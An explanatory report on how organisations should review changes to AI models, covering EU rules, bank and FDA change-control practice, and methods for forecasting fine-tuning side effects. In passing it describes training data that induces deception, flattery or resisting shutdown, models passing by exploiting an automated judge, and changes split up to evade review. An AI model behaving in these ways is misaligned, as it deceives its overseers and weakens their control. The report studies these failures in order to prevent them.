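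The July regulation also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply. These systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when an update would make it safer.

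Companies have little official guidance on which changes count as substantial modifications. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies must therefore rely largely on their own reading of the Act's requirements to judge whether a retrained model still meets them.

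### Changes in capability and the passage of time

AI developers worry most about the new capabilities of a retrained model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's most advanced models and concentrates on severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For models subject to the EU's rules, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating its published report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Causes could include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use or integration of the model, or a serious incident.

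OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

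OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. These help it decide whether to add safeguards or update the report.

A change in capability is a more relevant measure than a count of arithmetic operations, but somebody has to detect it. The framework gives no figure for a "material" change, and the lighter evaluations that could reveal one are optional. If OpenAI skipped them, it might treat a model's capabilities as unchanged because it hadn't tested for changes. The exception for an imminent release has a different weakness, since planned releases can be delayed.

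The result also depends on which tests a developer runs. For example, the knowledge test missed the misalignment in Costa and Vicente's models. A developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, so this trigger comes too late to decide whether a training run should go ahead. Reviewers have to base that decision on a forecast.

A time limit triggers a review without anyone having to forecast a change's effects. If the support company carries out a Level 3 review every six months whatever has happened, it will eventually examine changes that everyone judged too small to matter. It will also notice changes outside the model, such as customers using the assistant for something new. But at Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release nearly 900 versions between reviews, so a time limit works better as a backstop than as the main trigger.

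### Severity of possible harm

Banks have long had to decide which statistical models deserve the most scrutiny. In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance since 2011, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, a model's *materiality* depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier.

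The regulators separate materiality from *inherent risk*, which comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data. A simple model that prices every mortgage may therefore need closer oversight than a complicated one that hardly affects any decision. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

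SR 26-2 lets the timing and extent of validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes, among other things, and sets no fixed categories of model change. It recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting how it uses the model. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

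SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore sets no standard for a US bank that fine-tunes a customer chatbot, and the regulators expect the bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, reported in July that the regulators planned to request information on generative and agentic AI.

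The distinction between materiality and inherent risk is still useful for chatbots because it directs attention to what depends on the model's answers. But a severity trigger can also miss risky changes, because reviewers can only rate the harms they think of. Anthropic's edit, a word limit in a coding assistant's prompt, looks harmless, so a rule based on severity alone would probably have given it the lightest review. The definition of severe harm also matters, since mistaken refunds could ruin the support company with losses far below OpenAI's figure of $1 billion.

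### Five changes to the support assistant

No single trigger works for every change, so the support company should check all of them and use the highest level of review that any of them indicates. Someone outside the proposing team should choose the level, because that team has an interest in a quick review. The company might sort five proposals as follows.

| Proposed change | Level | Main reason |
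|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt to ask for shorter answers | 1 | It gives the assistant no new powers, and staff can reverse it in minutes |
| Repeat an approved fine-tune with the latest three months of conversations | 2 | The method is familiar, but the weights and some of the data are new |
| Fine-tune on 20,000 past conversations for the first time | 2 | It may change behaviour that the conversations never mention |
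| Move to a new base model | 3 | Earlier test results came from different weights |
| Add a tool that issues refunds | 3 | A wrong answer can now cost money immediately |

None of these changes would meet the Commission's compute threshold. Even moving to a new base model would not, because someone other than the company does the training.

The prompt edit gets the lightest review, but it still needs a broad set of regression tests, because Anthropic's narrower tests missed the problem in Claude Code. The level of review also depends on the edit's content. An instruction to stop checking customers' identities would be just as short and easy to reverse, but customers' data might leak before anyone noticed, so that edit belongs at Level 3.

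For the repeated fine-tune, reviewers can focus on what is new. If the company changed its refund policy during the three months, some of the latest conversations will contain the old rules. The first fine-tune gets the same level of review but takes more work, because nobody has yet checked the data source, the cleaning or the training settings. If tests show that the model refuses requests much less often after the first fine-tune, the company should move that change to Level 3.

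The company has to test how a new base model responds to the existing prompt, whether it uses the tools correctly and whether it refuses the right requests, even if it beats the old model on every published benchmark. The company also has to replace any adapter trained for the old weights.

Adding the refund tool doesn't change the model's weights and may not change any test score. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month and wrongly approves 1% of them. Staff currently process each refund and can catch those 100 mistakes. With the tool, the assistant would pay them out, which at $60 each would cost $6,000 a month. The cost will rise if people discover which stories persuade the assistant to pay. A team that wants a lighter review can often get one by proposing a safer design. In this case, the company could reasonably use Level 2 if the tool only prepared refunds for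 staff to approve.

### Large changes split into small ones

Any rule based on the size of a change can fail when a large change is made in small steps. Suppose the support company relaxes its rules and lets fine-tunes on up to 2,000 new conversations go through at Level 1. A team could then train a model on 20,000 conversations in ten batches without any tester from outside the team examining it. Monthly updates would have the same effect, even if the team had no intention of evading review.

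Compute can also add up across modifications. A company that modifies a model four times, each time using 10% of the original training compute, uses 40% in total, though no single modification exceeds a third. The paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines that set the one-third threshold refer to the compute used "for the modification" and don't state whether to add up a series of modifications. By contrast, the Act explicitly uses cumulative compute for its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model has systemic risk. The Commission expects providers to keep monitoring that total throughout the model's lifecycle.

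The support company can count cumulatively too. If a rule checks each change separately, ten changes just under the limit can pass without a fuller review, even though they add up to almost ten times the limit. A cumulative rule checks the total size of all changes since the last fuller review. With a limit of 2,000 conversations, a first batch of 2,000 would pass at Level 1, but a second batch of 2,000 would bring the total to 4,000 and require Level 2. After that review, the count returns to zero.

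Some changes can't be measured in numbers and added up. Suppose the company first lets the assistant read payment records, then adds a tool that prepares refunds for staff to approve, and finally edits a setting so that refunds under $100 no longer need approval. Each step looks modest compared with the one before, but together they amount to the refund tool that the company placed at Level 3.

To catch such cases, the reviewer can compare the proposed system with the last one that passed a Level 3 review, then sort all the differences as if they were a single proposal. The record has to cover the whole system, because one team may have added the tool and another may control the setting. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, since models may depend on each other or share the same data and assumptions.

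Cumulative counting sometimes triggers an unnecessary review, such as when a team adds a line to the prompt and later removes it. Comparing the whole system with the last fully reviewed version avoids this, because the two edits cancel out. It also protects against small losses that go unnoticed from one release to the next. But this comparison only works if the reviewed version stays fixed until the next Level 3 review. If every Level 1 approval created a new starting point, a team could again make a large change in small steps.

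## Getting a range of future changes approved in advance

An organisation that keeps making the same kind of change can review the procedure once and then check only that each new version follows it. The support company might do this for a fine-tune it repeats every three months. Medical device makers in the US already have a formal way to do this, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass, and submits this plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application.

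Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for a device that uses AI. FDA reissued this guidance on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The basic method seems to be the same. FDA's web page for the reissued version (2025) doesn't list what changed, but it describes the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) also mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios, both of which were in the earlier text.

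Although the guidance isn't binding, manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. FDA generally regards a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The agency can seize such devices or seek a court order against the maker.

### What a plan must contain

The 2024 text asks for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Three kinds of change may qualify:

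- retraining on new data of the same type to improve measured performance;
- accepting new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner;
- adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once the maker has enough data about them.

All of these changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also expects to exclude most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for, because it finds the safety of such changes hard to judge in advance. Changes too small to need an application don't belong in the plan, and the maker only has to record them.

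In the *modification protocol*, the maker explains how it will carry out and check each change. The first component, data management, covers how the maker will collect new data and decide the correct answer for each case, for instance by having several clinicians read the same scan. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If the maker plans to reuse a test set, FDA asks how the maker will stop developers from gradually learning what the set contains.

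In the retraining component, the maker states which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift in the inputs. For performance evaluation, the maker specifies its metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. The tests must also cover any specification that the change might affect by accident.

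Finally, the update procedures describe how the maker will deliver a new version to users, what it will tell them and how it will monitor the results. FDA suggests that makers consider criteria for rolling back an update. It also suggests a table that links every planned change to its methods for all four components, so that a reviewer can see which tests apply to each change.

The *impact assessment* compares the device after each individual change with the unmodified device. It describes the benefits and risks, including bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks. It also has to cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, if a plan allows both retraining and a new type of scanner, the maker has to consider how a retrained model would perform on images from the new scanner.

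### A retrained patient monitor

One of six hypothetical examples in FDA's 2024 text is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan lists one change, retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the device's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, may be no more than a fixed margin below the original's. FDA leaves the figures blank, but if the original detected 90% of episodes and the margin were two percentage points, the retrained version would have to detect at least 88%.

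The retraining then goes as follows:

1. The maker collects new data and retrains the model as the protocol describes.
2. It tests the retrained model with the protocol's methods. False alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays above 88% even after allowing for statistical uncertainty.
3. It updates the labelling with the new performance figures and informs users.
4. It records the change in its own quality system and releases the new version without a new application.

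In a second scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this claim to the device's approved uses, the maker needs a new application, because the plan did not include this use or any method for testing predictions about a patient's future condition.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't carry it out as the plan describes. In another of FDA's examples, the plan allows a maker to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. The maker then has to use a different standard for correct answers than the protocol specifies, so it needs a new application. This is strict, but otherwise a maker could respond to disappointing results by switching to a standard that makes the software look better.

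### When a retrained model misses its acceptance criteria

FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails its evaluation and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. The maker may rerun the test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. A fault in the computer that ran the test might qualify.

Unlimited retesting would make the criteria much weaker. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker draws a fresh sample of patients for each attempt. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

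The maker also can't lower the acceptance criteria on its own, because changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application. It can still ask FDA to authorise the retrained device separately, with whatever evidence it has.

### How manufacturers use the plans

Most AI-enabled devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A separate review, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile because they would leave only 15 devices with plans for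 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has identified. One barrier may be the work of specifying tests for changes that are still years away. A company that rarely updates its device might find it simpler to apply for approval each time.

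The quality of the plans is also hard to judge from the public record. Eglovitch reports that, of the 43 plans, 90% had a publicly reported list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Some of the missing parts may be in the confidential plans but not in their public summaries. Even a complete summary doesn't show that the acceptance criteria are demanding. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence, so some hospitals may have to read revised instructions to learn that a device has changed.

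Radiology accounts for 15 of the 28 plans in the 2024 review. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, retrained it under an authorised plan. The updated device had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). Its performance in each patient subgroup also had to be acceptable compared with the previous version's, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

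This is a conventional change in which people retrain a model and test it before release. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update automatically, but Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any AI device that keeps learning while in use. Experience with these plans therefore provides little evidence about continuous retraining.

### Whether the method works for general-purpose language models

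The patient monitor does one job, and two error rates describe most of its performance, so FDA can tell whether a change is still within the intended use and whether the change worked. A general-purpose assistant might draft a contract in one conversation and discuss a medical symptom in the next, which makes it harder for its developer to define the intended use or the acceptance criteria.

Much of the modification protocol would still be useful. Any developer can withhold test data from its training team, set criteria before training, compare a candidate with both the original and the latest version, and refuse to release a candidate that fails. A plan also suits companies that release new versions as often as Cursor does. The support company could write an internal plan for the fine-tuning it does every three months.

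| Part of the plan | What the support company might write |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fine-tune the same base model, with the same settings, on the latest three months of conversations between customers and human agents |
| Changes outside the plan | A new base model, new tools, or training text written by another model |
| Data | Remove personal details and expired refund rules, and keep a test set that the training team can't open |
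| Acceptance criteria | Fewer unnecessary handovers to staff, with refund accuracy and refusals of harmful requests no more than one point below the first approved version |
| After a failure | Record it and keep the current model |

The company can't easily copy FDA's independence. A manager who approves an internal plan can also waive it when a deadline is close, whereas a device maker that ignores its plan risks legal action.

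In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess devices built on generative AI. The paper is not policy or even draft guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail, but Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised. FDA reasons that doctors qualify without being tested on every case they might meet, so perhaps a device could too. The maker would test the device on up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its role, calculating doses and answering consistently when a user rephrases a question. After a change, the maker would run the same tests again, possibly under a predetermined plan. A panel of clinicians could set the standard for questions with no single correct answer.

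This is the best case for extending the plans, because it offers measurable criteria for open-ended answers. A product built on a language model can also have a fixed intended use. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc for use under clinicians' supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system that contains a deterministic protocol.

The approver hasn't seen the future model, so *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that a maker could declare an upper bound on the probability that a retrained model will fall below a stated standard. The maker could estimate this bound by repeating the training many times. If all of n independent runs meet the standard, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 runs that all meet the standard, which a maker may be able to afford for a small adapter but not for a frontier model. The bound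 also applies only if conditions stay the same, but the support company's next three months of conversations may include a new product or refund policy.

The main argument against extending the plans is that a developer can't list everything a change to a language model might affect. The list for the patient monitor is fairly short. A plan for a language model could include a test for emergent misalignment, but not for a side effect that nobody has discovered yet.

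New abilities are another problem. When the patient monitor learns to predict instability, FDA can stop the maker from promoting it for that purpose, and doctors can keep using it as an alarm. If a general-purpose model becomes better at finding security holes in software, its users can exploit that ability immediately, regardless of the documentation. A plan for such a model would need upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as minimum scores. An unexpectedly large gain would then require a full review, even if every other result had improved.

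Automated grading also makes the criteria less certain. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. If the same judge both selects a candidate and decides whether it passes, the candidate could pass by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any change a judge has selected.

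The system around a model also changes after approval. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that AI agents keep changing after their makers have assembled the evidence for release, through new models, tools, retrieved documents and policies. A plan that covers only retraining would miss most of these changes. Some may also come from a supplier. FDA is asking for advice on how device makers should detect changes to other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

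Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) estimates that formal FDA policy on generative AI could take months or years. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that some of the ideas for monitoring devices after release may need new legal powers. The EU's AI Act exempts planned changes but doesn't specify how detailed a provider's plan must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

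On present evidence, advance approval makes sense for a product with a narrow purpose, such as the support assistant, if the plan includes broad safety tests as well as task tests. It is a poor fit for major releases of general-purpose models, because developers usually make those releases to add abilities that nobody has yet assessed. These developers could still use a plan for small, repeated repairs, such as retraining a model that formats its tool calls incorrectly. The plan should cover a repair only if the model's scores on a wide range of other tests barely change in either direction.

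## Estimating the effects before the training run

A company that approves a fine-tune in advance has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It can examine the training data, measure how the current model responds to them, and carry out smaller runs. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how much computing the full run needs. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the support company's 60 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations (roughly six per weight per token), which one modern data-centre GPU can complete in less than a day. The company could simply train the candidate and test it. A developer whose run occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks has much more reason to forecast. Checking the data takes little enough effort to be worthwhile in both cases.

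### Checks on the data

The support company should first record where each of its 20,000 conversations came from, including the date and who wrote the replies. The date shows which refund policy applied, and replies written by an older chatbot may carry hidden traits.

The next step is to find duplicates, because a stock reply that agents pasted 900 times has about 900 times the influence of a reply that appears once. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. MinHash is a common method for finding near copies. It splits each conversation into overlapping runs of, say, five words, hashes each run to a number, and keeps the smallest number. If s is the number of runs found in both of two conversations divided by the number found in either, their smallest numbers match with probability s. The fraction of matches across 200 hash functions is therefore a good estimate of s,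 and it doesn't require a word-by-word comparison.

A moderation classifier can flag openly harmful content. A pattern search finds most email addresses and card numbers, but finding names and home addresses requires a language model or a human reader. Some conversations identify a customer without naming anyone, for instance by mentioning a rare illness. Replacing names with a placeholder keeps the text readable, but the assistant may then learn to greet customers as "[NAME]".

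The company also has to keep its test conversations out of the training data, or the candidate model could score well by having memorized them. A search for long runs of shared words will find copies. Dividing the data by customer is safer than dividing it by conversation, because someone who wrote four times about the same broken kettle could otherwise have conversations in both the training and test sets.

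Simple statistics can even forecast how well a fine-tune will do its main job. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, the knowledge test, from 14 measurements of the dataset, such as its size and share of near duplicates, and 10 from a trial run of 100 training steps. On 370 runs that were not used to build the predictor, 95.1% of forecasts were within three points of the true score. But the study needed more than 1,300 fine-tunes of one model, and few companies have that many. A forecast of MMLU scores also provides little information about safety.

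### Effects that no single example shows

Suppose each conversation gives the model a random push of size 1 towards or away from apologising, plus a consistent push of 0.05 towards it. Over 50 conversations, the consistent pushes total 2.5 and the random variation is about 7 (√50), so someone reading them will probably not notice the tendency. Training on 20,000 conversations adds the consistent pushes up to 1,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 141.

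*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of datasets built to exploit this gap. One method filters an ordinary dataset, without changing any answers, to keep those that become more probable when a system prompt describes the unwanted behaviour. This worked for four of the eight behaviours tested. Automated searches worked far more often and brought the collection to 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

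Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose one behaviour, from a list of eight, that each dataset would produce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets produced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets produced. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

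These datasets are harder to judge by reading than most, because the search favoured ones that fooled language models. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But the problem occurs in ordinary work too. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that turned out, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to have made the model more dishonest.

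A language model is therefore worth using as a second reader, but it needs a good procedure. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 failures, such as deception or flattery, became significantly more common. They measured forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Leading language models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

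In their own system, which scored 0.801, a language model searches the whole dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. A second step rates how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines the rating for the failure in question, how often that failure occurred in earlier fine-tunes, how often the untrained model already shows it, and the highest rating for any failure.

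The system's predictions are still far from reliable. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were failures, but only about 22% of the cases in the original test set were failures. If it is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about four in ten of its warnings would be correct at that lower rate. Its predictions of no failure would be correct 89% of the time, compared with 78% for a forecaster who never predicted a failure. Chen and colleagues also tested only datasets of 1,000 examples and measured failures with multiple-choice questions.

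Using the forecasts to clean training data had some success. On 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set, a filter based on them removed examples that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Models trained on the rest gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

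### Tracing influence through gradients

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular behaviour. It applies the one-step approximation for side effects to single examples. After a training step on example z at learning rate η, the loss on a test example z′ changes as follows:

change in L(z′) ≈ −η∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

For example, if a model has two weights, with ∇L(z) = (3, −1), ∇L(z′) = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01, the dot product is −7 and the loss on z′ rises by 0.07. If z′ is a request for a phishing email paired with a refusal, that refusal becomes about 7% less likely. The formula can detect this effect even if the training example is about parcels and shares no words with the request, because it measures whether both examples depend on the same weights.

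The support company could choose 100 tests of refusals and refund rules, average their gradients, and take the dot product of that average with each conversation's gradient. It would then inspect or remove the conversations with the most negative dot products. Computing 20,000 gradients takes about as much compute as one pass of training, or a third of the planned run.

The approximation becomes less accurate over a long run. The gradients are computed at the starting weights, and after a thousand steps the same conversation would have a different gradient. The formula also ignores curvature, which causes an error that grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. Many training programs rescale the step for each weight, so the weights don't move by exactly −η∇L(z). Adding up the results also treats every conversation as if the model saw it first, although some examples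 may matter only because of what the model learned from earlier ones.

The first step can still be informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this step was already linked to broad misalignment, and that the strength of the link depended on the intent in the data. But Schreiber and Goldstein's models usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so the first step may not show how large the effect will become. A team can recompute the dot products at versions saved during training, but by then it has paid for part of the run.

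A more careful method, *influence functions*, corrects for the curvature of the training loss. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a seven-billion-weight model with four datasets, each half benign and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model much less "evil", as rated by another model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds, not counting a large calculation needed beforehand. Kowal and colleagues define influence at the weights of an already trained model, so this version is better suited to tracing a fault after a pilot than to forecasting.

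Tracing a trait to training data from a single test example can also pick up the wrong features of that example. In one case, the test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions traced it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Kowal and colleagues got more relevant results by replacing the test answer with a direction inside the model that represents the trait being traced.

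### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a way to find such directions, called *persona vectors*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure is automated and needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers questions, sometimes instructed to show the trait and sometimes to avoid it. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The persona vector is the average activation when the model is told to show the trait minus the average when it is told to avoid it.

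To score a training example with prompt x and answer y, the team also has the current model write its own answer, y′. Here a(x, y) stands for the activations produced by the prompt and answer together:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A positive score means that the training answer is further along the trait's direction than the answer the model would have written itself. The score subtracts the model's own answer because training on an example that matches its present behaviour changes the model little. The average score over a dataset indicates how far training might shift the trait, and individual scores show which examples to inspect.

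*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the Anthropic study found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. Because that movement can only be measured after training, the correlation is stronger evidence that the vector measures the trait than that it can predict the trait before training.

Kowal and colleagues' experiments test the data scores more directly. When the training data were close in subject to the trait, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions, the scores picked out harmful examples better than influence functions did. They were less reliable on school mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where a simpler version that skips the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. This weakness matters because the Anthropic study found that wrong mathematics could make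 a model more evil. Persona vectors may therefore miss some side effects that a human reader would also miss.

The simpler version did well on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. With the full English set, the model scored 2.3 out of 100 for evil and 67 for following instructions. With only the 5% of examples the filter rated safest, it scored 0.8 for evil and still 67 for following instructions. The simpler version took 57 seconds to rate 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds when the model's own answers were included.

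Using persona vectors requires access to the model's activations, which a company that fine-tunes through a provider's service usually doesn't have. Someone also has to name the trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) avoid having to name traits for preference data by using a sparse autoencoder to list the features that differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers. A person then decides which features the model should learn. The method revealed unwanted patterns in Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and models trained on Dolci did become easier to jailbreak.

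### Pilot runs

A pilot run trains the model on part of the data, or trains a smaller model, and tests the result. Unlike a forecast from the data alone, it can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for, if the tests are broad enough. It also catches practical faults, such as a formatting error that teaches the assistant to write both sides of a conversation.

A pilot on part of the data detects common patterns well but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 conversations contain promises that agents should not have made. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two on average, with a 13% chance of containing none (0.95⁴⁰). Some effects also need a large amount of data or a long run, so a short pilot could teach the model the task and stop before any misalignment appears.

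*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory repeatedly retrains to resist new attacks. Before full-scale training, the Safin team runs a small pilot for each combination of attack source and training method, using the same number of examples each time to make the results comparable. Equal samples can understate the value of a source that has many more examples, so if such a source does only modestly well, the team repeats its pilot with more data before ranking it. The best combinations go on to full-scale training, where they still have to pass tests of safety, helpfulness on harmless requests and instruction-following.

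Results from a smaller model often carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82% had the same effect on a model with 14 billion. In tests on five other models, 72% of the datasets affected all five. Companies most need pilots for the datasets whose effects are hardest to predict, but pilots on other models are least reliable for these, since only 53% affected all five models.

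A pilot on a small model could miss the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code caused mainly in very large models, and a pilot on a different model could miss subliminal learning almost entirely.

The training method should match as well. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 other traits. They compared the resulting patterns by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Applying the same supervised fine-tuning to the other models predicted a model's side effects fairly well, at 0.71. Reinforcement learning towards the same trait on the same model predicted them less well, at 0.42. Telling the model in a system prompt to show the trait scored 0.58 and required no training. Claude Opus 5.5, given only a description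 of the experiment, reached about 0.35.

Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A company planning to fine-tune an assistant to be more accommodating could therefore first try a system prompt with the same aim and run its refusal tests on the prompted model.

The most informative pilot uses the same base model, training method and settings as the planned run, and deliberately includes suspicious or rare examples. The support company could train a pilot on 2,000 conversations for about a tenth of the full run's computing cost. But testing the pilot properly would cost as much as testing the real candidate, so for a run this small the company may as well train on all its conversations.

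### A guaranteed limit on forgetting

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use their region of safe weights to guarantee against forgetting instead of estimating it. The guarantee holds for any data or training algorithm used in the update.

The region is a box that gives every weight an allowed interval. To check a box, a program calculates the range of possible values for every number the model computes. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. After a second weight with the same interval, it lies between 1.62 and 2.42. The program counts a test example as correct only if the right answer still scores highest with the worst values in these ranges. It enlarges the box as long as the accuracy counted this way stays high enough. During the update, any weight that leaves its interval is reset to the nearest end of it.

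The guarantee covers average performance on inputs like those in the test sample, with a margin that depends on the sample's size. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 85% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy on the sample has to be at least 88.9%. In principle the method works for any measure with fixed upper and lower limits, but the experiments certified only accuracy.

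They also used very small models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only one network in full, a handwritten-digit recogniser with two small convolutional layers and one further layer. For hate speech and sentiment, they left the large language models unchanged and updated a single layer that classified the models' output. Learning two digit-recognition tasks took 43 seconds with their method, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

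This method is hard to use on a whole language model mainly because the ranges widen with every layer, as in the example above. In a deep network, the intervals for early layers may have to be so narrow that those layers hardly change. The support company could use the method today for a small classifier that decides which messages go to staff, but not to protect the assistant's refusals.

### Costs and blind spots

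The methods fail in different ways, so a company gains more by combining two or three than by refining one.

| Method | Cost | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
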